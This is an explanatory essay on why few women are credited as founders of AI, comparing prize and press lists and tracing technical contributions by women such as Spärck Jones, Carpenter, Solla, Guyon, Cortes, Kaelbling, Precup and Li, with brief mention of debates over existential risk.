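# Why few women are counted among the founders of AI, and whether women researchers judge AI risk differently

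## The people called the founders of AI, and two questions put to women researchers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things for which people use intelligence, such as understanding language, recognising objects and solving problems. The field has had its name since 1955. Almost all the people whom prize committees, historians and journalists credit with starting it are men. Interviewers have asked women researchers about this and, sometimes in the same conversation, about whether AI is dangerous. Both questions are reasonable, but they concern different matters.

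### Machine learning, neural networks and existential risk

Most current AI is based on machine learning. In ordinary programming, a person writes out the steps that the computer follows. To make a computer recognise cats this way, a programmer would have to write rules for what a cat looks like, which is very hard. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies many pictures, some labelled "cat", and a learning algorithm finds the patterns that connect the pixels to the label. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM 2019) used this example to explain the work behind its Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

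A neural network is one kind of program that can learn like this. It consists of layers of simple computing elements called "neurons", which only loosely resemble brain cells. Each neuron influences others through connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strong the influence is. Changing the weights changes what the network computes, so training a network means searching for weights that give good answers. "Deep learning" is machine learning with networks of many layers.

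Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. A hiring program that treats women unfairly does real harm but is not an existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, draws a similar distinction in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He separates relatively short-term risks, which come mainly from people misusing AI while humans are still in charge, from a second kind. The University of Toronto, where he is an emeritus professor, introduced a conversation with him about this second kind as a warning that the world could lose control of the technology. In May 2023 Hinton signed a short public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) listed Yoshua Bengio, another neural network pioneer,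 and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the other signatories.

### Dartmouth, 1955

The first people to be called founders of AI earned the title by writing a grant application. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for support for a "2 month, 10 man study" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They based the study on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. All four authors were men. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester managed research at IBM and Claude Shannon was a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) traces the first use of the term "artificial intelligence" to this document.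 The Rockefeller Foundation funded the project, and many people now regard the eight-week workshop of 1956 as the field's founding event.

In 1955, "10 man" was an ordinary way to count the people on a job, so the phrase has little significance. A later passage on "neuron nets" is more informative. In it, the four proposers wrote that considerable work already existed and listed people who had done it, including Uttley, Rashevsky and his group, Farley and Clark, Pitts and McCulloch, Minsky, and Rochester. So they did not claim to have begun research on neural networks. They named a field, set out seven problems for it and brought people together, and later writers took that as the beginning.

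### The "godfathers" and the Turing Award

For most people who follow AI today, the founders are a later group. On 27 March 2019 ACM gave the 2018 Turing Award, worth $1 million, to Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun for breakthroughs that had made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". ACM called them "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution" in the headline of its press release. Bloomberg News used the more familiar word the same day in its headline, *Canadian artificial intelligence 'godfathers' win Turing Award* (2019). A week later Vanian (2019), in *Fortune*'s newsletter *Eye on A.I*, described the three as "otherwise known as" the godfathers of deep learning. The BBC's *AI 'godmother' Fei-Fei Li says she is 'proud to be different'* (November 2025) dates the wide use of the nickname from this award. Bloomberg used it on the day of the award, so it was probably already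 in circulation before the prize established it.

Hinton called the award "sort of an acceptance by the computer science community that this stuff isn't crazy", in the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*. According to ACM, he had argued for machine learning since the early 1980s, decades before the award, and by the early 2000s only a small group remained committed to neural networks.

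Contributions and founder status should therefore be considered separately. A contribution is something a person did, such as a proof, a program or a collection of data, while founder is a status that other people confer through prizes, histories and the press. Establishing a contribution requires the dated paper or program and some sign that later researchers built on it. Citations and headlines are enough to establish that someone has founder status, but they are evidence about the people who wrote them as much as about the person they praise.

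ACM's press release has several examples of people who contributed without being counted as founders. Hinton wrote his 1986 paper on backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust the weights in a network, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. He invented the Boltzmann machine, an early network that could learn for itself which features of its data mattered, with Terrence Sejnowski. He did his 2012 work on image recognition with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Bengio developed generative adversarial networks, which create images, with Ian Goodfellow, and LeCun worked out the modular design of learning software with Léon Bottou. None of these seven collaborators shared the award, and all are men. A woman's absence from a list of founders is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own, because most contributors of either sex are absent. A stronger test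 is whether women are left out more often than men who did comparable work.

Women have won the Turing Award, but for work in computer science outside AI. The laureates include Frances Allen (2006), Barbara Liskov (2008) and Shafi Goldwasser. Allen worked on compilers, the programs that translate code from one programming language into another, and Liskov on programming languages and system design. Part of the reason so few women have won may be that too few are nominated. The Wire Science reported that ACM's president at the time, Cherri Pancake, found the situation "very disturbing", and that Robert Tarjan, a 1986 laureate, said computer scientists needed to nominate more women and that he could think of several who deserved the award.

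### Two more prizes, and the first woman

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave that year's Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield and Hinton "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Hopfield's network stores pictures as states of low "energy", an idea taken from the physics of magnets. Given a damaged picture, it lowers the energy step by step until it reaches the most similar saved picture. Hinton based the Boltzmann machine on this network. The Academy's announcement credits the machine to Hinton and does not mention Sejnowski, whom ACM had named as co-inventor five years before. Men can also lose credit in this way, even within a few years.

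In 2025, seven people won the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, a British award of £500,000, for "Modern Machine Learning". The Royal Academy of Engineering credited Bengio, Hinton, Hopfield and LeCun with the algorithms, and Jensen Huang and Bill Dally of the chip company Nvidia with the hardware that runs them. It credited Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University and the only woman of the seven, with the data, because she had created ImageNet, a database of millions of labelled pictures.

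Who counts as a founder of AI depends a good deal on how the achievement is defined. The prize committee could include Li, who had built the best-known dataset, because it counted data as one of the foundations of machine learning. ACM had rewarded work on deep neural networks, and the Nobel committee had rewarded discoveries that made such networks possible. Neither definition covers a collection of pictures, however important.

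### Lists in the press

In December 2023 the *New York Times* published "Who's Who Behind the Dawn of the Modern Artificial Intelligence Movement", a list of twelve people, all of them men. VentureBeat, a technology news site, printed the names the next day: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Bill Gates, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton, Reid Hoffman, Elon Musk, Satya Nadella, Larry Page, Peter Thiel, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg. Eight of them founded or run companies and two are venture capitalists. The other two are Hinton and Yudkowsky, whom the *Times* described as an "internet philosopher".

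VentureBeat objected chiefly to the omission of Li, and the objection was fair. The *Times* said that the twelve people it listed had worked for more than a decade to fuel AI before chatbots became popular, and Li had done that. But the list, which included no women, also left out Bengio and LeCun, two of the three "godfathers" of AI. It mostly recorded who had money and companies, so it is poor evidence of how anyone judged women's research.

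Others replied with names of their own. In The Conversation, Zena Assaad named Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly chief decision scientist at Google; Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in AI systems; and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. Brookings, a Washington research institute, published a longer list of 37 people, *Recognizing the (un)Hidden Figures in AI* (2025). The compilers chose people for their public accomplishments and their prominence outside the industry, then had others in the field confirm the choices. Most of the 37 work on bias, law, auditing or policy, eight hold posts at Brookings, and Li is not among them. The list is useful as a guide to people who influence how societies use AI, but it does not name the women whom a better list of technical founders would have included. Finding them requires going back to the research itself.

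*Time* magazine named "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year in December 2025. PBS identified the eight people on one of the covers. The two women were Li and Lisa Su, the head of the chip company AMD. Five of the six men had been on the *New York Times* list. According to Fortune (2025), the magazine's editor, Sam Jacobs, wrote that its choices had included more women than *Time*'s founders could have imagined, "though still not enough".

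| Year | List | People | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Authors of the Dartmouth proposal | 4 | 0 |
| 2019 | Turing Award for 2018 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 | *New York Times* "Who's Who" | 12 | 0 |
| 2024 | Nobel Prize in Physics | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering | 7 | 1 |
| 2025 | *Time* cover, "Architects of AI" | 8 | 2 |

The six lists have 36 places in total, filled by only 23 different people, two of them women. Hinton appears four times. Everyone in this table who won the Turing Award or the Nobel Prize also won the Queen Elizabeth Prize. A famous prize makes its winner an obvious choice for the next one, so the rows are not six separate judgements.

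### Li and the word "godmother"

The press, rather than a prize, gave Li the title "godmother of AI", and she has been uneasy about it in several interviews. "I would never call myself that," she told CBS News, adding that she did not know how to balance her discomfort against the fact that men are always called godfathers of something. According to Fortune (2024), her first reaction was to cringe and reject the title. She decided not to fight it, to encourage other women in science and engineering, and asked, "If women are so readily rejecting that title, where is our voice?"

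Li gave the same reason to the BBC in November 2025, on the day King Charles was to present the Queen Elizabeth Prize. She said she would not call herself godmother of anything, but that refusing the title would miss a chance for women scientists to receive this sort of recognition. For the sake of the young women she works with, she was "okay now accepting this title". *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* (Gioino, 2026), a story about war, still used the name for Li a year later, when she was chief scientist at AMD.

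Li accepts the name because it may help other women, a reason that has little to do with who invented what. By contrast, people came to use the men's titles simply to describe their work.

### The two questions

The BBC's article also covered the dangers of AI. Hinton has spoken of an "extinction-level threat", and LeCun has written that apocalyptic warnings are overblown. Li called her approach "pragmatic". She thought disagreement among scientists was healthy, but said that the extreme rhetoric on both sides concerned her and that she wanted public discussion to keep closer to facts and science. Hinton and LeCun are both men and share a nickname and two prizes, yet they disagree about whether AI could end in catastrophe, so founder status evidently does not determine a researcher's view of the risk.

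One short article thus contained both questions that women in AI face: why there are so few women in the field, and what they think of AI risk. Answering the first requires dated records of who did which work, the base rate (the share of women in the pool from which the founders came), and comparisons of the credit women and men received for similar work. Answering the second requires reasons and evidence about what AI systems can do, how they might fail, and whether people could keep control of them.

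## Women's work in machine learning and neural networks

AI researcher Luccioni (2023) responded to talk of the fathers and godfathers of AI with a Twitter thread about its "mothers". She named six women, from Ada Lovelace in the nineteenth century to Isabelle Guyon in the 1990s, and wrote that contributions like theirs are often overlooked. Papers, obituaries and interviews show fairly well whether women did the work, but it is harder to establish whether people overlooked it. Most of the papers had several authors, so the fair comparison is between the recognition the women received and the recognition their male co-authors received.

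### Programming ENIAC

The earliest case dates from the Second World War, before AI had a name, when about 100 people known as "computers" calculated firing tables for the US Army's shells by hand. The work required solving nonlinear differential equations. But the army treated it as clerical and hired women, most of them with degrees, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania then built ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, to do the same calculations faster.

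Adele and Herman Goldstine, a married couple who ran the hand calculations, chose six of the women to operate ENIAC: Kathleen McNulty, Frances Bilas, Betty Jean Jennings, Ruth Lichterman, Elizabeth Snyder and Marlyn Wescoff. ENIAC had no programming language, so the six studied its blueprints and set up each calculation using its wiring and some 6,000 switches. They also traced faults, sometimes crawling inside the machine to replace a vacuum tube.

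On 14 February 1946 Arthur Burks, one of ENIAC's engineers, showed the machine to the press. It added 5,000 numbers in a second and computed a shell's trajectory in less time than the shell would take to land. Reporters wrote about an "electronic brain" and hardly mentioned the operators. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to the engineers' belief that hardware mattered more and that programming was an extension of the "subprofessional" work women had done by hand. It also says the army wanted the machine to look autonomous, though this is a judgement about motives and less certain than the rest.

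ENIAC's operators were pioneers of programming but only distant forerunners of AI, because the machine did not learn anything. Luccioni overstates the connection in her thread by thanking Betty Holberton, the later name of Elizabeth Snyder, for the ideas behind today's generative models, because Holberton wrote a "generative" program in the early 1950s. That program generated other programs for sorting data, and it shares only the word "generative" with neural networks that produce pictures or text.

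### Margaret Masterman's language research unit

In the 1950s Margaret Masterman, a former student of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, turned a discussion group into the Cambridge Language Research Unit. It occupied an outbuilding in the garden of a private house, had no official place in the university and relied on short-term grants for about twenty years. *Karen Spärck Jones*, a British Academy memoir (Pulman, 2010), describes the unit's main project as translation by computer.

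One obstacle was ambiguity, since a program that translates "bank" into French has to choose between the side of a river and a place for money. Most researchers at the time concentrated on grammar, but Masterman worked on meaning, and she thought a thesaurus could help. Roget's *Thesaurus* groups words under headings, and an ambiguous word appears under several. Because a coherent text tends to stay on a subject, the right sense should be the one whose heading also lists neighbouring words. In "Let's play a game", "play" appears under eight headings and "game" under thirteen, and the only one they share is "amusement".

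Karen Spärck Jones, who had studied history and philosophy, joined the unit in 1958 and developed this idea in her doctoral thesis. She tested the method by hand and found that it often failed because Roget had not listed a word under the heading she needed. So she tried to derive a better thesaurus automatically from "rows", small sets of words that can replace one another in a sentence. This did not succeed because computers of the 1960s had too little text, but Pulman reports that close variants of her methods have since worked on much larger collections.

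The official record gives Masterman too little credit for Spärck Jones's thesis. The unit could not award degrees, so Masterman's husband, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, was the formal supervisor. Spärck Jones remembered her meetings with him as pleasant but of little use to the work. Pulman names Masterman as the main influence on the thesis and the source of its central observation.

### Karen Spärck Jones and the weighting of words

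In the 1960s Spärck Jones moved from translation to information retrieval, the search for documents that answer a request. A typical experimental system stored a list of index terms for each document, and ranked documents by how many terms they shared with the request. She tried to improve the results by grouping related terms automatically, so that a search for one would also find the others. When this did not bring the gains she expected, she looked for the cause and found that very common terms dominated the groups and brought in mostly irrelevant documents, as she recalled in *IDF term weighting and IR research lessons* (Sparck Jones, 2004).

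Librarians judged how specific a term was by the precision of its meaning, so "cocoa" was more specific than "beverage". Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, proposed treating a term as more specific the fewer documents it appears in. In one of her test collections, the stem "flow-" appeared in 144 of 200 documents, and could therefore do little to separate the documents a user wanted from the others, whatever its meaning.

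She showed that ignoring very common terms made searches worse. About half the terms in the requests were very common. In one collection, deleting them reduced the largest share of relevant documents that a search could find from 75 to 25 per cent. She therefore kept every term and gave the rare ones more weight.

Her formula starts from a function f(n), the smallest whole number m for which 2 to the power m is at least n. In a collection of N documents, a term that occurs in n of them has this weight:

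weight = f(N) − f(n) + 1

For example, somebody might search a collection of eight documents for work on "pruning a speech network". The word "network" occurs in all eight, "speech" in three and "pruning" in one. Since f(8) is 3, f(3) is 2 and f(1) is 0, the weights are as follows. The last column gives the version most people use now, the logarithm of N/n.

| Term | Documents containing it | Weight in 1972 | log₂(N/n) |
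|---|---|---|---|
| network | 8 | 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
| speech | 3 | 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 | 1.42 |
| pruning | 1 | 3 − 0 + 1 = 4 | 3 |

Suppose document A contains "network" and "speech", and document B contains "network" and "pruning". A plain count gives each two matches, so they tie. With the 1972 weights, A scores 3 and B scores 5, so B ranks first because "pruning" appears in almost no other document in the collection.

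Spärck Jones tested the weights on three collections, of 200, 541 and 797 documents. In all three, they beat plain matching by a statistically significant margin, and the gain was about as large as any obtained by other means, including carefully constructed thesauri. The collections were tiny even for the time, and she asked for tests on much larger ones.

A few months later Stephen Robertson, then a researcher at the body that published the journal, sent in a letter about the formula. In *term specificity* (Robertson and Spärck Jones, 1972), the two agreed that it was a rounded logarithm. Robertson also explained why to use one. If p is the chance that a random document contains a term, then log(N/n) is log(1/p), and adding the logarithms of several terms is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities. A document's score therefore measures how unlikely it is to share those terms with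 the request by accident, if the terms occur independently. The "+1" prevents rounding from reducing the weight of a term such as "flow-" to zero. Spärck Jones wanted to keep that term because many users asked for it.

Spärck Jones and Robertson wrote a paper together in 1976 on how a system can weight search terms once it knows that some documents are relevant. Let p now be the chance that a relevant document contains the term, and q the chance that an irrelevant one does. The best weight is then log[p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)], again assuming that terms occur independently. Robertson notes in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* that machine learning researchers would call this a naive Bayesian model. If the system knows nothing about relevance, it can set p to one half, which leaves log[(1 − q)/q]. Almost every document is irrelevant to any given request, so q is close to n/N, and for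 a rare term the result is nearly log(N/n). This gave a theoretical basis to the rule that Spärck Jones had found by experiment. City University London's *Inverse Document Frequency* dates the link between the two weights to a 1979 paper by Croft and Harper.

Researchers now call her measure inverse document frequency, or IDF. They usually multiply it by term frequency, or TF, the number of times the word occurs in the document. If document A mentions "speech" three times and B mentions "pruning" once, A scores 3 × 1.42, or just over 4, and B scores 3, so A now ranks above B. Many systems also adjust for length, so that long documents don't rank higher just because they repeat words more often.

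The idea took more than twenty years to reach the public. Operators of commercial databases distrusted statistical methods. Then Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist and Spärck Jones's husband, gave a summary of the work to Michael Burrows, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation who needed to search large amounts of text. Burrows and a colleague built the techniques into AltaVista, which the company launched in 1995. By 2010, Pulman wrote, almost all search engines used some version of the formula along with other factors.

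Spärck Jones was the only author of the 1972 paper, but in 2004 she wrote that Needham, as a mathematician, had easily suggested a suitable formula. Until she mentioned this, a man's contribution had appeared under a woman's name for three decades. The diagnosis, the experiments and the principle of discounting common terms without discarding them were hers. Term frequency came from others, chiefly Gerard Salton in the United States, who worked with abstracts and short texts where term counts were available.

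### Gail Carpenter and adaptive resonance theory

If new examples can change a neural network's weights freely, the network may lose what it learned from earlier ones, and if they cannot, it stops learning. Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg, both mathematicians at Boston University, called this the stability–plasticity dilemma in *Adaptive Resonance Theory* (1986). They designed a network that sorts patterns into categories without labelled examples and keeps its old categories as it forms new ones.

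An adaptive resonance theory (ART) network has two layers. Units in the first respond to features of the input, and each unit in the second stands for a category. Signals from the first layer make one category unit more active than the rest. That unit sends back its template, the pattern of features the network has learned for that category, and the first layer compares the template with the input. If they differ too much, a separate orienting subsystem switches the category unit off for as long as the input lasts, and another category unit becomes active. If they match closely enough, the network settles on the category and learns from the input. When no existing category fits, an unused unit starts a new one.

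A number called vigilance sets how close the agreement has to be. In ART 1, the version for inputs made of ones and zeros, the test is:

features shared by input and template ÷ features in the input ≥ vigilance

Carpenter and Grossberg illustrated the effect with two patterns of three features that agree on two. The ratio is 2/3, or 0.67, which is below a vigilance of 0.8, so the network puts them in separate categories. Adding the same 28 features to both patterns raises the ratio to 30/31, or 0.97. The patterns differ by no more than before, but the network now puts them in one category and drops the feature on which they differ from the template as noise. An external penalty for a mistake raises vigilance, and the network then learns finer distinctions.

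The method protects old learning because an ART 1 template can only lose features. A template with 31 features can change at most 31 times, however many inputs follow. But this also means that noisy inputs can gradually strip features from a template, and that the categories depend on the order in which the patterns arrive.

Grossberg had the original idea. In a patent specification on Google Patents, the applicants credit the basic principles to a paper he wrote alone in 1976. They credit Carpenter and Grossberg jointly with expressing a class of these networks as a system of differential equations, in papers of 1985 and 1987. Carpenter specialised in such mathematics. She wrote her 1974 doctoral thesis on equations for nerve impulses and spent the rest of the decade analysing how nerve cells fire in bursts, according to IEEE's *Gail Carpenter*. She probably contributed much of the analysis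 that turned a theory into networks with provable behaviour, though neither she nor Grossberg has said in print who did what in the joint papers.

Carpenter and Grossberg, working with students and colleagues, extended ART to continuous inputs and to learning from labelled examples. Engineers have used the networks for remote sensing, medical diagnosis and mobile robots. ART never became the basis of mainstream deep learning, which relies on backpropagation, and this alone may explain why few people outside the specialty know Carpenter's or Grossberg's name. ART did influence individual scientists, including a neuroscientist who describes in The Transmitter's *This paper changed my life* how the 1987 paper led to doctoral study in the department the two headed.

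### Sara Solla and Optimal Brain Damage

The women who came closest to the "godfathers" of deep learning worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where Yann LeCun built networks that read handwritten digits. LeCun's group needed to make its networks smaller. A network with too many weights can fit its training examples closely but do badly on new ones, while one with too few cannot learn the task. *Optimal Brain Damage*, a 1990 paper by LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla, gave a method for choosing which weights to delete.

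The simplest rule is to delete the smallest weights. But a small weight may sit where the network is very sensitive to it. The three researchers wanted each weight's "saliency", meaning the rise in error that its deletion would cause. Deleting thousands of weights one at a time to find out would take far too long, so they estimated the effect from the shape of the error around the trained network. If each weight uᵢ changes by a small amount δuᵢ, the change in the error E is approximately:

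δE = Σ gᵢδuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδuᵢδuⱼ (for i ≠ j)

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to a weight. The number hᵢᵢ is its curvature, or how sharply the slope itself changes, and hᵢⱼ describes how two weights interact. Two assumptions remove most of this. After training, the network sits at the bottom of a valley in the error, so the slopes are zero. The researchers also ignored the interactions, because a network with 2,600 weights has about 6.5 million of them. (They had already left out all higher-order terms.) Deleting weight k means changing it by −uₖ, which leaves the saliency:

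sₖ = hₖₖuₖ² / 2

Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its curvature is 0.08. Its saliency is 0.08 × 0.5² / 2, or 0.01. Another weight is only 0.1, but its curvature is 4, so its saliency is 4 × 0.1² / 2, or 0.02. Deleting the second weight would increase the network's error twice as much, even though it is a fifth of the size of the first. The method computes the saliency of every weight, deletes some of the lowest, retrains the network and repeats.

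On a digit network with 2,578 adjustable weights, the formula predicted the rise in error well for the first 800 or so deletions, after which the interactions it ignored began to matter. With retraining, the network performed almost as well as before even after the researchers removed about 1,500 weights, or 60 per cent. They also used the saliencies to redesign an earlier network by hand and found, to their surprise, that they could remove an entire layer. The redesigned network made slightly fewer mistakes classifying new digits.

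The paper traces the fast procedure for computing curvature to LeCun's 1987 doctoral thesis. Sara Solla, a physicist, had pursued a separate line of research. She co-wrote two of the three theoretical studies the paper cites to support the claim that oversized networks generalise badly, one as first author and the other with John Denker and others. This suggests that she contributed theory about generalisation and LeCun contributed the algorithm, but the paper does not specify each person's contribution.

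Its best-known successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, includes the missing interactions between weights and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. Hassibi and Stork (1992) introduced it in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*. On a very small test network, it was the only one of three methods that always removed the right weights. Hassibi and Stork also used it to prune a network to 1,560 weights, where an earlier design would have needed 18,000, and the smaller network generalised better. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh adapted this line of work to large language models in *SparseGPT*, so researchers still use curvature to measure a weight's importance.

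### Isabelle Guyon, Corinna Cortes and the support vector machine

Elsewhere at Bell Laboratories, a group developed a rival to neural networks. In *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (1992), Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik described what people now call the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM takes examples of two classes, plotted as points, and finds the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap, or margin, between them. Only the points at the edge of the gap, the support vectors, affect where the boundary goes.

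Vapnik had worked on straight boundaries of this kind in Moscow in the 1960s, but many problems need curved ones. A program can produce a curved boundary by adding new features, such as the product of every pair of pixels, and then finding a straight boundary in the larger space. An image of 16 by 16 pixels has 32,896 such products. The method in the 1992 paper avoids computing them. It needs only the dot product of any two examples, a single number found by multiplying their matching features and adding the results. A function called a kernel calculates that number for the larger space directly from the original pixels.

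For example, the dot product of the points (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1, or 5, and the kernel squares it to get 25. The longer method first replaces each point (a, b) with three features, a², √2ab and b². The points become (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), and their dot product is 9 + 12 + 4, which is also 25. The kernel avoids computing the extra features, so it takes almost the same amount of computation for thousands of them as for three.

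In a 2016 account on the website KDnuggets, Guyon recalled that Vapnik had suggested that her husband, Boser, program the old method with straight boundaries. She then proposed adding kernels, which she knew from work that Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer had done in the Soviet Union in 1964. On this account nobody invented the SVM alone, since Vapnik supplied the margin, the three Soviet researchers supplied the kernel, Guyon proposed combining the two, and Boser wrote the program. This is one participant's memory after 25 years, but it is specific and credits the men's contributions.

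The 1992 method had a weakness. It required a boundary with every training example on the correct side, so a single mislabelled digit could distort the boundary or make the problem impossible. Corinna Cortes and Vapnik removed this requirement in *Support-Vector Networks* (1995). Their "soft margin" allows each example i an amount of slack, ξᵢ, and charges for it. In the form that textbooks use, the algorithm minimises

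½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

where xᵢ is the example, yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to its class, and w and b define the boundary. A smaller w means a wider margin. Take a boundary at zero on a line, with w = 1 and b = 0, and an example labelled +1 that lies at −0.5, on the wrong side. The condition becomes −0.5 ≥ 1 − ξ, so the example needs a slack of 1.5 and adds 1.5C to the cost. If C is large, the algorithm will bend the boundary a long way to avoid such errors. If C is small, it accepts a few in return for a wider margin.

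Cortes and Vapnik did not say which of them thought of the slack. Kristin Bennett and Olvi Mangasarian had used a similar device in 1992 to separate overlapping classes, though without the same margin. The soft margin made the SVM practical for messy data, and the SVM was among the most widely used machine learning methods for about fifteen years.

Guyon also helped develop a neural network design that later became common. In *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network* (1993), Jane Bromley, Guyon, LeCun, Eduard Säckinger and Roopak Shah used two copies of the same network, with identical weights, to detect forged signatures on an electronic pen tablet. Each copy turns one signature into a list of numbers, and a final unit compares the two lists. During training, the weights change so that two genuine signatures by one person give similar lists, while a genuine signature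 and a forgery give different ones. A bank could then enrol a new customer by storing one list of numbers, whereas an ordinary classifier would need many examples from every customer and retraining for each new one. Researchers later used the same design to compare faces. Luccioni's thread lists siamese networks among Guyon's inventions, but Bromley is named first on the paper, and she is another woman who appears on hardly any list of AI pioneers.

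### Leslie Kaelbling and Doina Precup in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and reward. The standard theory assumes that the learner always knows the state of the world, but a robot with imperfect sensors does not. Operations researchers had a model for such cases, the partially observable Markov decision process, and Luccioni credits Leslie Kaelbling with adapting it for AI and robotics. She did this with Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1998).

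Their best-known example has a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, opening the other earns 10, and listening loses 1 but locates the tiger correctly 85 per cent of the time. The solution is to plan with probabilities instead of known states. After one growl from the left, the chance that the tiger is there rises from 50 to 85 per cent. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5 points. A second growl from the left raises the chance to 97 per cent and the expected value to about 6.7 points. A robot that plans this way can work out when gathering more information is worthwhile.

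Doina Precup worked on how programs can reach distant goals, which is hard for a learner that plans one tiny step at a time. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), Richard Sutton, Precup and Satinder Singh proposed "options". An option is a course of action, such as "go to the doorway", defined by the states in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs and a probability of stopping in each state. The three proved that a program can plan and learn with options using much the same mathematics as for single actions. In their example of a building with four rooms, options let information about the goal spread a room at a time instead of a square at a time. Precup developed the idea in her doctoral thesis, with Sutton as a supervisor. In 2017 she and two students, Pierre-Luc Bacon and Jean Harb, showed how a program could learn its own options.

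### Fei-Fei Li and ImageNet

By 2006 most researchers in computer vision were trying to improve their algorithms, but Fei-Fei Li thought a shortage of training images was holding the field back, since common datasets covered at most a few hundred kinds of object. She set out to collect images for most of the nouns in English. *ImageNet: A Large-Scale Hierarchical Image Database* (2009) introduced the resulting dataset. Jia Deng was the first author, followed by Wei Dong, Richard Socher, Li-Jia Li, Kai Li and Fei-Fei Li, whose name came last because that place usually goes to the head of the laboratory.

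The team took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary database that Princeton researchers had organised into sets of synonyms. Pulman notes that these sets embody exactly the same idea as the "rows" in Spärck Jones's thesis, some 25 years earlier. For each set, the team ran image searches for the synonyms and their translations into other languages. Many of the pictures found were wrong, so the team used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to have people check them. Workers saw a definition and candidate pictures, and were asked whether each picture contained the object.

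Workers make mistakes, and some categories are harder than others. Fewer people can recognise a Burmese cat than a cat, for example. For each category, the team first had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures, then used how far they agreed to decide how many votes the other pictures needed. When the researchers checked a sample of 80 categories, 99.7 per cent of the labels were correct. The 2009 version had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories, and the database eventually passed 14 million in about 22,000. In a 2015 TED talk, Li said there had been almost 50,000 workers, in 167 countries. Like the operators of ENIAC in 1946, they did skilled checking that the whole result depended on, and the public does not know their names.

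From 2010 the team ran an annual contest with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test picture and was marked wrong if none was right. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, with error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 per cent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a deep neural network with 60 million weights. Their best entry, which averaged several networks and used some additional ImageNet pictures, had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best team.

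Because of that gap, much of the field switched to deep learning. The network needed an algorithm from the 1980s, fast graphics chips and a dataset of more than a million labelled pictures from Li's team. Li did not invent the learning method, but its inventors could not have demonstrated it so convincingly without a dataset of that size.

### Who received credit, and who did not

The ENIAC operators are the clearest case of neglect. Their work was essential and the press reported on the machine in detail, but the engineers left them out. Masterman's case is less certain. Three people who had worked in her unit, Spärck Jones, Yorick Wilks and Martin Kay, received the Association for Computational Linguistics' Lifetime Achievement Award, and she did not. But she died in 1986, and the association first gave the award in 2002.

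Spärck Jones's colleagues recognized her work, but she lacked job security for much of her career. Cambridge employed her on a series of temporary research posts from 1968 to 1988, when she was already famous in her field, and made her a professor only later. According to the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Karen Spärck Jones*, she won the main research award in information retrieval in 1988, the computational linguists' lifetime award in 2004, the Allen Newell Award in 2006 and the Lovelace Medal of the British Computer Society in 2007, the year she died. *The Times* of London commissioned an obituary when she died, *Karen Spärck Jones*, which traces today's search engines to her research. The New York Times published its obituary, *Overlooked No More* (2019), almost 12 years late, in a series about people whose deaths it had failed to report.

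Carpenter received a major award of the International Neural Network Society and was the first woman to win the IEEE's pioneer award for neural networks. She was the only woman among the 17 pioneers interviewed in *Talking Nets* (Anderson and Rosenfeld, 1998), where she shared a chapter with Grossberg, who also had one to himself. Yet Grossberg feels overlooked too. He told the interviewers that he had devised a neural network model as a student in 1957–58 and had published at least fifty papers on it by the 1980s, when people who did not know the literature named it after John Hopfield. Hopfield has since won a Nobel Prize. Grossberg is not a neutral judge of his own priority, but his complaint is the same one that people make on behalf of women.

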